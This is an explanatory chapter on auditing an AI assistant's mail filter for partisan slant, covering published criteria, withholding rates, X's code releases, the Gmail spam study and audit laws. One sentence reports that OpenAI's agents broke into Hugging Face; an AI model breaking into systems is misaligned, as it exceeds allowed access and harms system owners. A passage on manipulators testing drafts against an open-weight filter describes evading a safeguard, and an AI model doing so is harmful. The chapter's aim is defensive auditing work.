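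## What does publishing a filter's criteria show?

A filter that held back the proxy form and delivered the accusation would suit the member well, but she has only the developer's word that hers works that way. Publishing the criteria could give her more evidence, though how much depends on what the developer publishes.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check | What can still go wrong |
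|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Whether the rules themselves favour one side | The model may apply fair rules unfairly |
| List of blocked items | Every entry, including any critics or competitors | The list leaves out anything a model judges as it arrives |
| Code | The order of the steps, and who is exempt | The code doesn't contain what the model has learned |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and thresholds | How the filter scores messages that the outsider makes up | The developer may be running a different version |
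| Withholding rates | How often the filter withholds each kind of material | The material may or may not have deserved it |
| A reason for each decision | Whether the reason fits that message | The filter may apply the same reason to one side only |

Anyone who can read the settings will find out if the developer slants the filter by lowering the threshold for one side, as it could in the ten-message example. But if the model instead scores that side's messages too high, the policy, code and threshold can all be identical to those of an unslanted filter. An outsider would have to run the model or count what it withholds to detect the slant.

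### Working backwards from the rates

The slanted filter withheld one of the five messages in favour of the claim and three of the five against, so its rates were 20% and 60%. Suppose the developer publishes both figures. The member has read four messages in favour and two against, and she now knows that 80% of the messages in favour reach her and 40% of those against. She can divide:

4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 in favour, and 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 against.

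Five messages arrived on each side, so she returns to even odds without seeing any of the withheld ones. A written policy would not let her do this. "We withhold threats, invented experts and false deadlines, whichever side they support" is a good rule, but it gives her no number to divide by, and the developer of the slanted filter could publish the same rule.

The developer has to report the rates separately for each side. If it publishes only the overall rate, 40%, she will infer that 6.7 messages arrived in favour and 3.3 against. Her odds will then be about 10 to 1, or 91%, which is further from the truth than the 80% she started with.

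Rates are also averages. If the filter withholds each message against the claim with a probability of 60%, she will read exactly two of the five only about a third of the time. If she reads one, she will infer that 2.5 arrived, and if she reads three, she will infer 7.5. The developer could prevent these errors by telling her how many messages it withheld on each side that week.

A more serious problem arises when some of the mail is manipulative. Suppose the mail also includes the five manipulative messages from the earlier example, all in favour of the claim, and the slanted filter catches all five. It has now withheld six of ten messages in favour and three of five against, or 60% on each side, so the published rates look even-handed. If she corrects for them, she will infer ten messages in favour and five against and arrive at odds of 32 to 1, which is the result the manipulators wanted.

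She needs to know the rate at which the filter withholds sound messages on each side. The developer can't get that rate from a log, because somebody has to judge which of the withheld messages were sound and decide which side each message is on.

### One policy, several readings

A written policy would be more useful if software applied it faithfully, and some recent models are meant to do that. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that take a written policy and a text and judge whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". The consumer association could write its own definition of manipulation, publish it and name the model that applies it. Anyone could then download the same model and test the policy on their own mail.

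OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the accuracy of the two models. In one test, a model had to classify each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every answer was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, about the same as GPT-5's 43.2%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, since a model that is right about each policy 86% of the time would get five out of five right only 47% of the time. On a set of moderation examples from 2022, both models had an F1 score of 82.9%, a measure that is low if a model either flags many harmless items or misses many harmful ones. Neither test was about manipulation.

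OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A supplier may therefore have to choose between a filter whose criteria people can read and a more accurate one whose criteria are only implicit in its training data.

Different models can also apply the same policy very differently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models Bluesky's moderation policy and the same 1,000 random posts. The researchers themselves judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. In one comparison, two models flagged 6.7% and 7.5%. Shieldstral, which its makers had trained to follow whatever policy a customer supplies, flagged 34.2%, while the general-purpose model it builds on flagged 9.7%.

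The models mostly agreed about posts that Bluesky had already labeled. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Where Gemma labeled a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, Qwen often labeled it safe and cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers often disagreed about which model had decided better. The study did not examine whether such differences work against any particular group. But "manipulative" is at least as open to interpretation as "rude", so a biased model could probably cite a real rule for every message it withheld. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) raises the same concern about slurs that a group has reclaimed, since a policy may not make clear when a word is an insult and when it is a sign of belonging.

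Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues used the rules of Hive, the company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels. Adding detailed rules to the bare definitions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. If a developer publishes a one-page summary of a long policy, the summary may therefore predict the developer's decisions poorly.

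### Blocklists that researchers had to decrypt

Makers of web filters in the 1990s mostly kept their blocklists secret, as the ACLU complained, and some encrypted them. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which made it illegal to break the technical locks on copyrighted works, so a researcher who decrypted a blocklist to read it risked breaking the law.

The Act lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions that last three years. U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2000) lists only two in the first round, one of them for lists of websites blocked by filtering software. Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who studied these filters, argued for keeping that exemption in *Plea For A DMCA Exemption*. He pointed out that evidence of what the filters blocked had played an important role in court, including in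 a case about filters in the libraries of Loudoun County, Virginia, and another about the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law that pushed libraries to install them.

The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2003 in a narrower form. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's notice that year, it covered commercially marketed software that blocks websites, but not software that only protects computers from damage or only stops email. It would not have covered a filter for the member's mail. Supporters asked for the exemption again in the next round, and Finkelstein argued for it again in *Censorware Exemption Reply Comment*. The Librarian granted six exemptions in November 2006, none of them for blocklists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2007).

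The exemption had allowed researchers to decrypt vendors' blocklists, but it never required vendors to publish anything. It also helped only because the list was stored on the researcher's own computer. An assistant's filter often runs on the developer's servers, so outsiders have no local copy to decrypt. A model that judges each message as it arrives also has no blocklist. The closest equivalent would be a record of the mail it withheld, which the member, but not the public, should be able to read.

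### What X's code revealed

X's three releases of its ranking code show the uses and limits of publishing code. At the first release, in March 2023, Elon Musk promised that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see (quoted in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, 2026).

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained why the code Twitter released did not fully show how its algorithm worked. The models that ranked tweets were trained on users' past behavior, and Twitter could not publish them without violating users' privacy. The code also left out the formula that weighed likes, replies and retweets because engineers changed it too often, so Twitter published it separately. Twitter withheld even the training code for most of the classifiers that detect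 rule-breaking posts, fearing that people would game the system. Narayanan considered this omission significant because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone.

The code did reveal that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Readership didn't necessarily rise by the same factor, and only Twitter could measure the change. But outsiders could still act on the disclosure. For example, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports a suggestion that the FTC might require Twitter to label such tweets as advertising if the boost counts as paid promotion.

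The January 2026 release was in some ways less informative. X now ranked posts with a model similar to Grok, the assistant from Musk's AI company, and it left out the weights for likes and replies "for security reasons". The Engadget article *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) cites researchers who said they could not audit anything with the release. One of them, Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, said they had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

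X went much further in August. It restored the weights, added the systems that filter out rule-breaking posts, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Clayton Bax's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (Onyx Digital Intelligence, 2026) examines the part that deals with spam replies. X's software never checks for coordinated spam in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score, from governments and from Grok. X did not mention any of this in its announcement.

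Publishing code is most useful for revealing exemptions, because they are policy decisions that an engineer has to write down somewhere. If a developer exempted its own assistant's remarks from screening, an outsider could find that by reading the published code. But X withheld the model's instructions for identifying spam, again to prevent gaming. Readers could therefore learn whom the filter exempts and what it does to a flagged reply, but not what it looks for. X also released only a small demonstration version of its ranking model, and says it runs a larger one.

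Bax also could not confirm that X runs the code it published. In July, Musk had said that outside reviewers would be able to check this, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). The check would have to be continuous, because Musk had spoken of updating the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. *A Code-Level Audit of X* tested its claims against one fixed version of the code.

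The instructions a company publishes for its model can differ from the ones it uses, as happened with Grok. In 2025 xAI explained a burst of antisemitic replies by quoting a line from the instructions it had given the model. The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of the published instructions and didn't find that line. He blamed a manual process for updating the public copy. Such a lapse isn't deceit, but it would have misled an auditor just as much.

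### When manipulators read the criteria too

X withheld its instructions to the model because spammers would read them, and the same objection would apply to publishing the criteria of a filter against manipulation. Narayanan doesn't think the objection outweighs the case for transparency, because a platform can detect gaming and build systems that resist it. He added that this is harder for a company that has just laid off many of its engineers.

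The risk that publishing a filter's criteria will help manipulators evade it depends on what the developer publishes. A manipulator learns little from a policy against threats and invented experts. If he removes them to comply, his message is less manipulative, which is the filter's purpose. He can game the filter if it relies on a crude sign of manipulation, such as certain phrases, because he can avoid those phrases and still manipulate people as before.

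Publishing a filter's weights is much more dangerous than publishing its criteria. A manipulator with his own copy of the filter can test drafts in private until one passes. If the filter stops 98% of drafts, he has about an 87% chance of getting at least one of 100 independent drafts through. Keeping the weights secret doesn't rule this out, because he can subscribe to the same assistant and write to himself. But the developer may notice an account that receives a hundred versions of one letter. A supplier that uses an open-weight model has already given up this chance to detect him.

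The rates at which a filter withholds messages hardly help a manipulator, because he can't learn from them how to rewrite his message. The member can still use them to correct her beliefs. The fear that people will game the filter is therefore a fair reason to keep its weights private, but a poor reason to refuse to publish the rates.

### Telling fewer people, or telling them later

A developer could show the weights and thresholds only to auditors. OpenAI accepted something similar for other purposes on November 16, 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, who will receive model checkpoints, source code and training data as each evaluation requires. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding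 is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but complains that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

These assessors are examining whether models might work against their developers, not whether the models favour one side of an argument. Still, the agreements make it hard to argue that no outsider can safely see such material. The member would have to trust the auditors instead of checking for herself, but she would have had to do that for model weights anyway.

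A developer could also delay publication, releasing its detailed instructions and thresholds three months after it stops using them, when they would be less useful to a manipulator. On the day a version takes effect, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. That would keep the developer from changing the text later without being detected, but it would not prove that the filter had followed the text. Delayed publication would come too late for Friday's vote. It would work mainly as a deterrent, and only if the developer expects someone to read the old versions and customers to care.

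The developer could also give the member a reason for each message it withholds, as the designers of PICS recommended in 1998. Platforms usually give reasons to the sender instead. X now lets some users see which labels it has put on their posts, and whether it has withheld a post in some country to comply with the law, according to Infobae's *X de Elon Musk lanza función para avisar a usuarios* (2026). In the European Union, the Digital Services Act entitles people to a statement of reasons when a platform demotes their posts. Bax reads the Act as also requiring platforms to report error rates for automated moderation, but not requiring them to publish instructions, weights or code.

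Explaining a filter's decisions to senders helps honest people correct mistakes, but it also helps manipulators. Giving the reason only to the member avoids most of this problem. If her assistant tells her it held back the neighbour's proxy form because of the deadline and the unnamed expert, she can open the email and check whether that is true.

The stated reason may not be the real one, however. OpenAI warns that the reasoning gpt-oss-safeguard displays can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. A filter can also be slanted even when its reasons are accurate. All three withheld messages against the claim might have contained a deadline, but so might two of the four messages in favour that she read. She would find nothing wrong if she checked the three reasons one at a time. To see the slant, she would have to look for deadlines in the messages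 the filter let through.

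## Can an audit detect a slanted filter?

Auditors can write pairs of messages that use the same technique for opposite sides, send them through the filter, and count how many it withholds on each side. This way they don't have to wait for comparable messages to turn up in somebody's mail. Researchers test employers for discrimination in a similar way, by sending out matched job applications under different names.

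### Writing the pairs

For the garden vote, one message might be the neighbour's email about the unsafe roof. The matching message might say that a lawyer has found the builder's contract unsafe, that the board is hiding her letter, and that members must sign a proxy form tonight or lose thousands by spring. Both cite an unnamed expert, allege a cover-up, set a deadline and warn of a loss, so an even-handed filter should treat them alike.

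The exception is a filter with information about the roof or the contract. If the roof is unsafe and the contract is fine, the filter should treat the two messages differently, and auditors who expected equal treatment would wrongly fail it. Auditors could avoid this by inventing a cooperative, so that there are no facts to check, but a developer that slants its filter on a real controversy may have no reason to slant it on an imaginary one. A partial solution is to have people from both camps rate every message for manipulation before the test, and to drop pairs in which they rate one message as more manipulative than the other.

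The pairs should also range from mild to blatant. In the ten-message example, the slanted filter treated the two sides differently only when a message deserved a middling score of 0.5 or 0.6. Auditors who sent only crude scams would have seen the filter withhold them all, and auditors who sent only mild letters would have seen it deliver them all, so neither group would have detected the slant.

### How many messages the test needs

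Even a fair filter will sometimes withhold more messages from one side by chance. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the filter withholds messages on the two sides, the number of messages the auditors need per side is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. A fair filter should fail the test only 5% of the time (5% significance), and a filter with a slant of this size should fail it 80% of the time (80% power).

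The filter in the ten-message example withheld 20% on one side and 60% on the other. The bracket is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, the squared difference is 0.16, and *n* is about 20. If the rates are instead 20% and 24%, the bracket is 0.3424, the squared difference is 0.0016, and *n* is about 1,680. Detecting a slant one-tenth the size therefore takes more than 80 times as many messages.

The formula treats the two sets of messages as unrelated, so auditors who compare the verdicts within each pair usually need fewer pairs. If the filter withholds only the first message in 4% of pairs and only the second in 8%, about 600 pairs are enough.

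A small test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of fairness. With 20 messages per side, auditors would catch a filter with rates of 20% and 24% only about 6% of the time, hardly more often than they would fail a fair one. A slant that small would do the cooperative member little harm, typically moving her from 50% to about 53% if she were due five sound messages on each side. But a developer with ten million users would be moving all of them in the same direction, so a regulator might care about the slant even if no single user should.

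### When everyone has a different filter

Sending 1,680 messages per side is easy if all users share one filter, because auditors can spread the messages over a few hundred accounts and add up the results. But if the filter learns from its user, each person in effect has a different filter, and adding up the results can hide a slant. For half the members, the filter might withhold 20% of messages in favour of the sale and 60% of messages against it, and do the reverse for the other half. The pooled rate would be 40% on each side, so the auditors would find no slant even though every member's filter was badly slanted.

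Pooling can still reveal an average slant, but not whether the member's own filter is slanted. To test hers for a small slant, auditors would have to send her 3,360 emails, and she would retrain the filter by opening, ignoring or reporting them. A test of 40 emails would be bearable and would probably catch a large slant. But if the auditors ran it on 1,000 people with fair filters, about 50 would seem to have slanted ones.

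Fresh accounts avoid the retraining, but they don't resemble anyone's real mailbox. The news site The Markup signed up a new Gmail account for presidential candidates' mailing lists and found that most of the emails went to the Promotions tab or the spam folder. Input's *This report about Gmail politics is scary* called the data fundamentally flawed because of how The Markup set up the account. If the member consents, the developer could solve the problem by giving auditors a frozen copy of her filter, so they could run thousands of messages through it without sending her any.

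### Campaign email in 2020

*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known audit of a filter for political slant. The researchers, at North Carolina State University, opened 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed the accounts to the mailing lists of both main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. From July to November 2020 the accounts received 318,108 emails.

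The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In those accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked 75.4% of Republican emails as spam and 95.8% of Democratic ones. Yahoo also marked Democratic emails as spam more often, by 14.2 percentage points.

The researchers used the other 12 accounts on each service to test whether users could correct the filter. Reading every email made almost no difference on any service. When the researchers repeatedly moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox, Gmail's rates fell to 5.3% for Republican emails and zero for Democratic ones, while Outlook's and Yahoo's barely changed. When they moved everything from the inbox to spam, Gmail's rates rose to 83.9% and 54.2%, respectively. A Gmail user could therefore nearly remove the gap, but only by regularly moving messages out of a folder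 that, as the researchers note, people rarely open.

Iqbal and colleagues knew that the two parties might write different emails. Ideally, candidates from both parties would have sent the same emails, but the researchers couldn't arrange that, so they searched their collection for similar emails from opposite parties. In one comparison they matched emails on ten features, such as length, capital letters and the number of links. In others they matched them on the words used for particular topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison. The researchers concluded that the sender's party appeared to play some role, though they had no reason to believe that any of the companies had created the bias deliberately.

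#### Google's objections

The Republican National Committee and two other party committees complained to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal contribution to Democrats. Google (2022) responded that the study covered only 34 Gmail accounts when Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users, and that 27 of the study's 153 days came after the election. It also said the researchers had left out signals its filter relies on, including senders' internet addresses and domains and whether bulk senders had proved their identity.

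The complaint about size is weak, because the 22 untouched accounts gave similar results and a thousand more new accounts probably would have too. The missing signals are a more serious problem. The researchers argued that internet addresses were unlikely to matter, because over 80% of each party's emails came through four large marketing services, two of which served both parties. But they could not see how many other Gmail users had reported each campaign as spam, and Google says such reports are key to its filter.

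Reports alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a filter withholds 80% of emails from senders whom many people have reported and 5% of emails from everyone else, whatever their party. If heavily reported senders account for 80% of one party's emails and 5% of the other's, the filter will withhold

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 65%

of the first party's emails and about 9% of the second's. Matching the emails on length and wording would not remove the difference, because the reports are not in the text.

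Whether that filter is slanted depends on why people reported the emails. If one party's campaigns wrote more often and invented more emergencies, the filter is right to treat their emails differently. If many users reported a party's emails because they disliked the party, the filter withholds equally manipulative messages at different rates, and it is slanted even though nobody at Google intended it. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations.

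Google has also argued in court that the same algorithm filters both parties' email, according to MediaPost's *Google Blasts RNC Over 'Demonstrably False' Spam Filter Claim*. Using one algorithm for both doesn't prove the filter is fair, since the slanted filter in the ten-message example also applied one model and one threshold to every message.

#### The disputes that followed

The Federal Election Commission found "no reason to believe" that Google had broken the law. Its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) relied on Google's credible claim that it filtered spam neutrally and for commercial reasons. This finding addressed Google's purpose, not whether the filter treated similar messages the same way. The commission also quoted the researchers' caution that they could not determine how much other users' spam reports had influenced the results.

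In a letter to Google's chief executive, reproduced by Vote Smart, Senator Josh Hawley wrote that the study's researchers had anticipated and refuted the explanation that Gmail was following users' preferences. But they had tested only how the filter responds to the account holder's own actions, not to those of millions of other people.

The RNC sued Google over Gmail's spam filter in October 2022 and lost. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026, holding among other things that an email service is not a "common carrier" with a duty to carry everyone's messages. The judges also thought a duty of care towards senders might discourage useful spam filtering, according to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* (2026). Goldman, a law professor, does not find the evidence of partisan bias in Gmail credible and thinks Republican emails may have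 set off the filter because they resembled spam. The RNC had alleged that the problem stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more email. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had changed the filter, because they had no record of what it did at the time.

The FTC had taken up the argument in August 2025, while the RNC's appeal was pending. *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), a letter to the head of Google's parent company, warned that blocking Republican messages while delivering "similar messages" from Democrats might be unfair or deceptive. A paired test could establish whether the messages were similar, but the letter relied mainly on press reports, including one that Gmail had flagged links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising site, as suspicious.

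In August 2026 Google announced that registered candidates, parties and political action committees could largely bypass Gmail's spam filter from September 8, as long as users marked fewer than 0.3% of their emails as spam. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) quotes a Democratic strategist who called this a "VIP lane" and feared that Google had given in to Republican pressure. Google said it wanted to give campaigns and users long-term clarity. A Republican strategist thought her party might now find out whether its emails went to spam because of politics or poor technique.

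The new rule applies equally to both parties, but it is a poor model for protective screening because people report emails that annoy them but not manipulation they haven't noticed. A campaign that frightened its supporters into donating could easily keep its report rate under 0.3%. The episode also shows how an audit that reports only unequal rates can do harm, because a developer can close the gap by letting more manipulative messages through.

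### Keeping the evidence

Iqbal and colleagues could do their study because all three services put spam in a folder that the user can open. An assistant that screens for manipulation should keep a similar folder of everything it withholds, with the original text, the score, the action taken and the filter's version. The member could then look for the board's reply, and auditors could sample the folder with her permission. Auditors would also need a sample of delivered messages to estimate what share of all sound messages the filter withholds.

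The developer can leave items out of a folder it controls, so a log that it can't secretly edit would be better evidence. Each entry would include a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing or deleting an old entry would break every later link. The assistant would send the newest fingerprint to the consumer association each day. If the developer rewrote last month's entries, the fingerprints would no longer match the association's copies. The association couldn't read anyone's mail from the fingerprints.

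Such a log shows that nobody has altered the entries, but the developer could still have left some out from the start. Auditors can check for this by sending their own test messages, since they know what they sent. If the developer leaves 5% of withheld messages out of the log and can't recognise the tests, auditors who have had 60 test messages withheld have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

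Logs also cover the time between audits. A developer that lowered the threshold for one side in the week before a vote would probably pass an annual test held in any other week. With a log, auditors could see which version and threshold the filter used in the week before the vote.

The third useful record comes from a second filter that runs on the same mail but blocks nothing. If the developer's filter withholds 200 of the member's messages in a year and the second filter would have delivered 40 of them, auditors can begin with those 40. The second filter has to receive all the mail before the first one removes anything, which gives another company access to the member's messages. Comparing the filters also doesn't show which one is wrong, and it misses any errors they share. Somebody still has to read the disputed messages, preferably people from both sides of the argument who don't know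 what either filter decided.

### Auditing a summary

Auditors can easily count blocked messages, but if the assistant rewrites or summarises a message, they first have to decide what counts as withholding. Suppose the assistant reduces the letter from the man in the wheelchair to "A neighbour supports the sale because of repairs". This is true, but it leaves out that he can't leave the third floor, which is the reason most likely to persuade the member.

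Auditors can turn some of this into a count by listing the points in each message beforehand and checking which ones the summary keeps. AI Forensics did something like this when it counted how often Apple's summaries kept a person's ethnicity. The sample-size formula works for such counts too, but the points in one summary are not independent, because a very short summary drops most of them together. Auditors therefore learn less from twenty points in four summaries than from twenty points in twenty summaries. A model may also summarise the same text differently each time, so auditors should have it summarise each text several times.

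A list of points does not capture emphasis or tone. An assistant might write that the board "explains" and the neighbour "claims", or put one side's best argument first and the other's last. Auditors could ask readers which side a summary favours, but the readers' own politics will affect their answers. Swapping the sides in half the summaries would help, because the same wording would then support the sale for some readers and oppose it for others.

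Digests of many messages are even harder to audit. How the assistant treats the lift letter may depend on what else arrived that day, so auditors have to test whole mailboxes instead of single pairs. They also need the exact summary the member saw, because the assistant might produce a fairer one if asked to summarize the original messages again.

### Outside tests and inside access

Auditors with ordinary accounts can test the filter people actually use without the developer's permission. Their main difficulty is that they see only verdicts. If the developer also lets them see scores, they learn much more from each message. In the ten-message example, the verdicts differed for only two of the five pairs, but the scores differed by 0.2 in all five. Auditors who can submit messages directly to the filter can also test thousands in an afternoon without sending them to anyone's inbox.

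Access to the model's weights and training data could let auditors explain a slant that outside tests have found. They might discover that labellers had marked one side's letters as fearmongering, or that the developer used a different threshold for messages about AI regulation. They could also search for rules that apply only to certain users or dates, which an outside tester would find only by luck. But weights are long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret, so the auditors would still have to run the paired test.

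A developer might give auditors with inside access a different version of the filter from the one its customers use. Outside tests don't have this weakness, so the two kinds of audit work best together. Auditors can use the inside information to decide which messages to write, then send them through ordinary accounts to check that the filter in use behaves the same way. Some claims need both kinds of audit, including Google's statement to the election commission that it doesn't exempt its own bulk mail, such as YouTube's, from Gmail's filter. Outsiders can't send mail as YouTube, so they would need the code or a reliable log to confirm this.

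Neither method shows why the developer built the filter as it did. To find out, auditors would have to interview staff and read internal messages. The member has little reason to care about the developer's purpose, since an accidental slant misleads her as much as a deliberate one, but it can matter a great deal in court.

### Who has to be audited

Four recent laws deal with audits of platforms or AI developers, but none clearly requires anyone to test an assistant's mail filter for slant.

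The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an audit for slanted filtering. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Among other things, the auditors check whether a company has assessed and reduced risks to freedom of expression and elections, including risks from its moderation systems. These checks could well cover a social network's suppression of one party's posts. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads information to the public, so the audit requirement doesn't seem to apply to a filter for private email.

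Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers when SB 315 was signed on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026) compares the requirement to the European one. The Illinois law applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and they hire their own auditors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It therefore likely covers the companies behind the leading assistants, but probably not their filters, since the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes a law about catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and serious safety incidents. A developer could pass the yearly audit with a filter that withheld three times as many letters from one side as from the other, unless it had chosen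 to include slant in its published safety framework.

California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't define those risks or mention viewpoint, so a designated organisation could examine a slanted filter if a developer asked it to, but no developer has to ask. The organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require those reports to include their findings about any company.

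A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. By that definition, an audit for slant would be covered only if another California law prohibited slant. A consumer association that only sent paired messages through a filter would probably not have to register.

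Any audit of a filter should copy one rule from AB 1405, which requires the auditor's report to list what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. A reader could then tell a filter that passed 1,680 pairs from one that passed 20, or an audit of the live filter from an audit of a copy. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone but the company, so the member might never see it.

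### Who pays

Under the European and Illinois laws, the company being audited hires the auditor. California's laws also allow the company to pay, with some safeguards. SB 813 lets a verification organisation charge market rates but bars it from making its fee depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. It also bars them from assigning anyone who held a relevant post at the company in the previous 12 months.

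These rules deal with the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor still wants to be hired again next year, and that depends on the company's goodwill even when this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. This incentive matters more for slant than for most things auditors check, because testing for slant leaves so much room for judgment. An auditor can choose mild pairs, test a quiet week, or stop at 20 messages per side, and then honestly report that it found no significant difference.

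Auditors may also depend on the developer for the resources they need. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813. Few auditors could pay that much themselves, though the free access doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

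A paired test from outside is much cheaper. The main expense is writing and rating the pairs, which a few consumer associations could share. Before testing, they could agree on the pairs, the number of messages and the pass mark, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan. Afterwards, they could release the messages so that critics could rerun the test. Developers could also pay into a common fund that a third party used to hire the auditors, so that no auditor depended on the company it was examining for its next contract.

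A government could run that fund, but the FTC's conduct is a reason for caution. Ferguson had no controlled comparison when he threatened Google with enforcement over partisan filtering, and the FTC had already demanded NewsGuard's records. An official who appointed the auditors could choose people who regard any filter that blocks his party's mail as slanted. It would be safer to let each side of a dispute nominate an auditor and have both auditors use the same pairs. If the auditors disagreed, the member could at least look at the messages they disagreed about.
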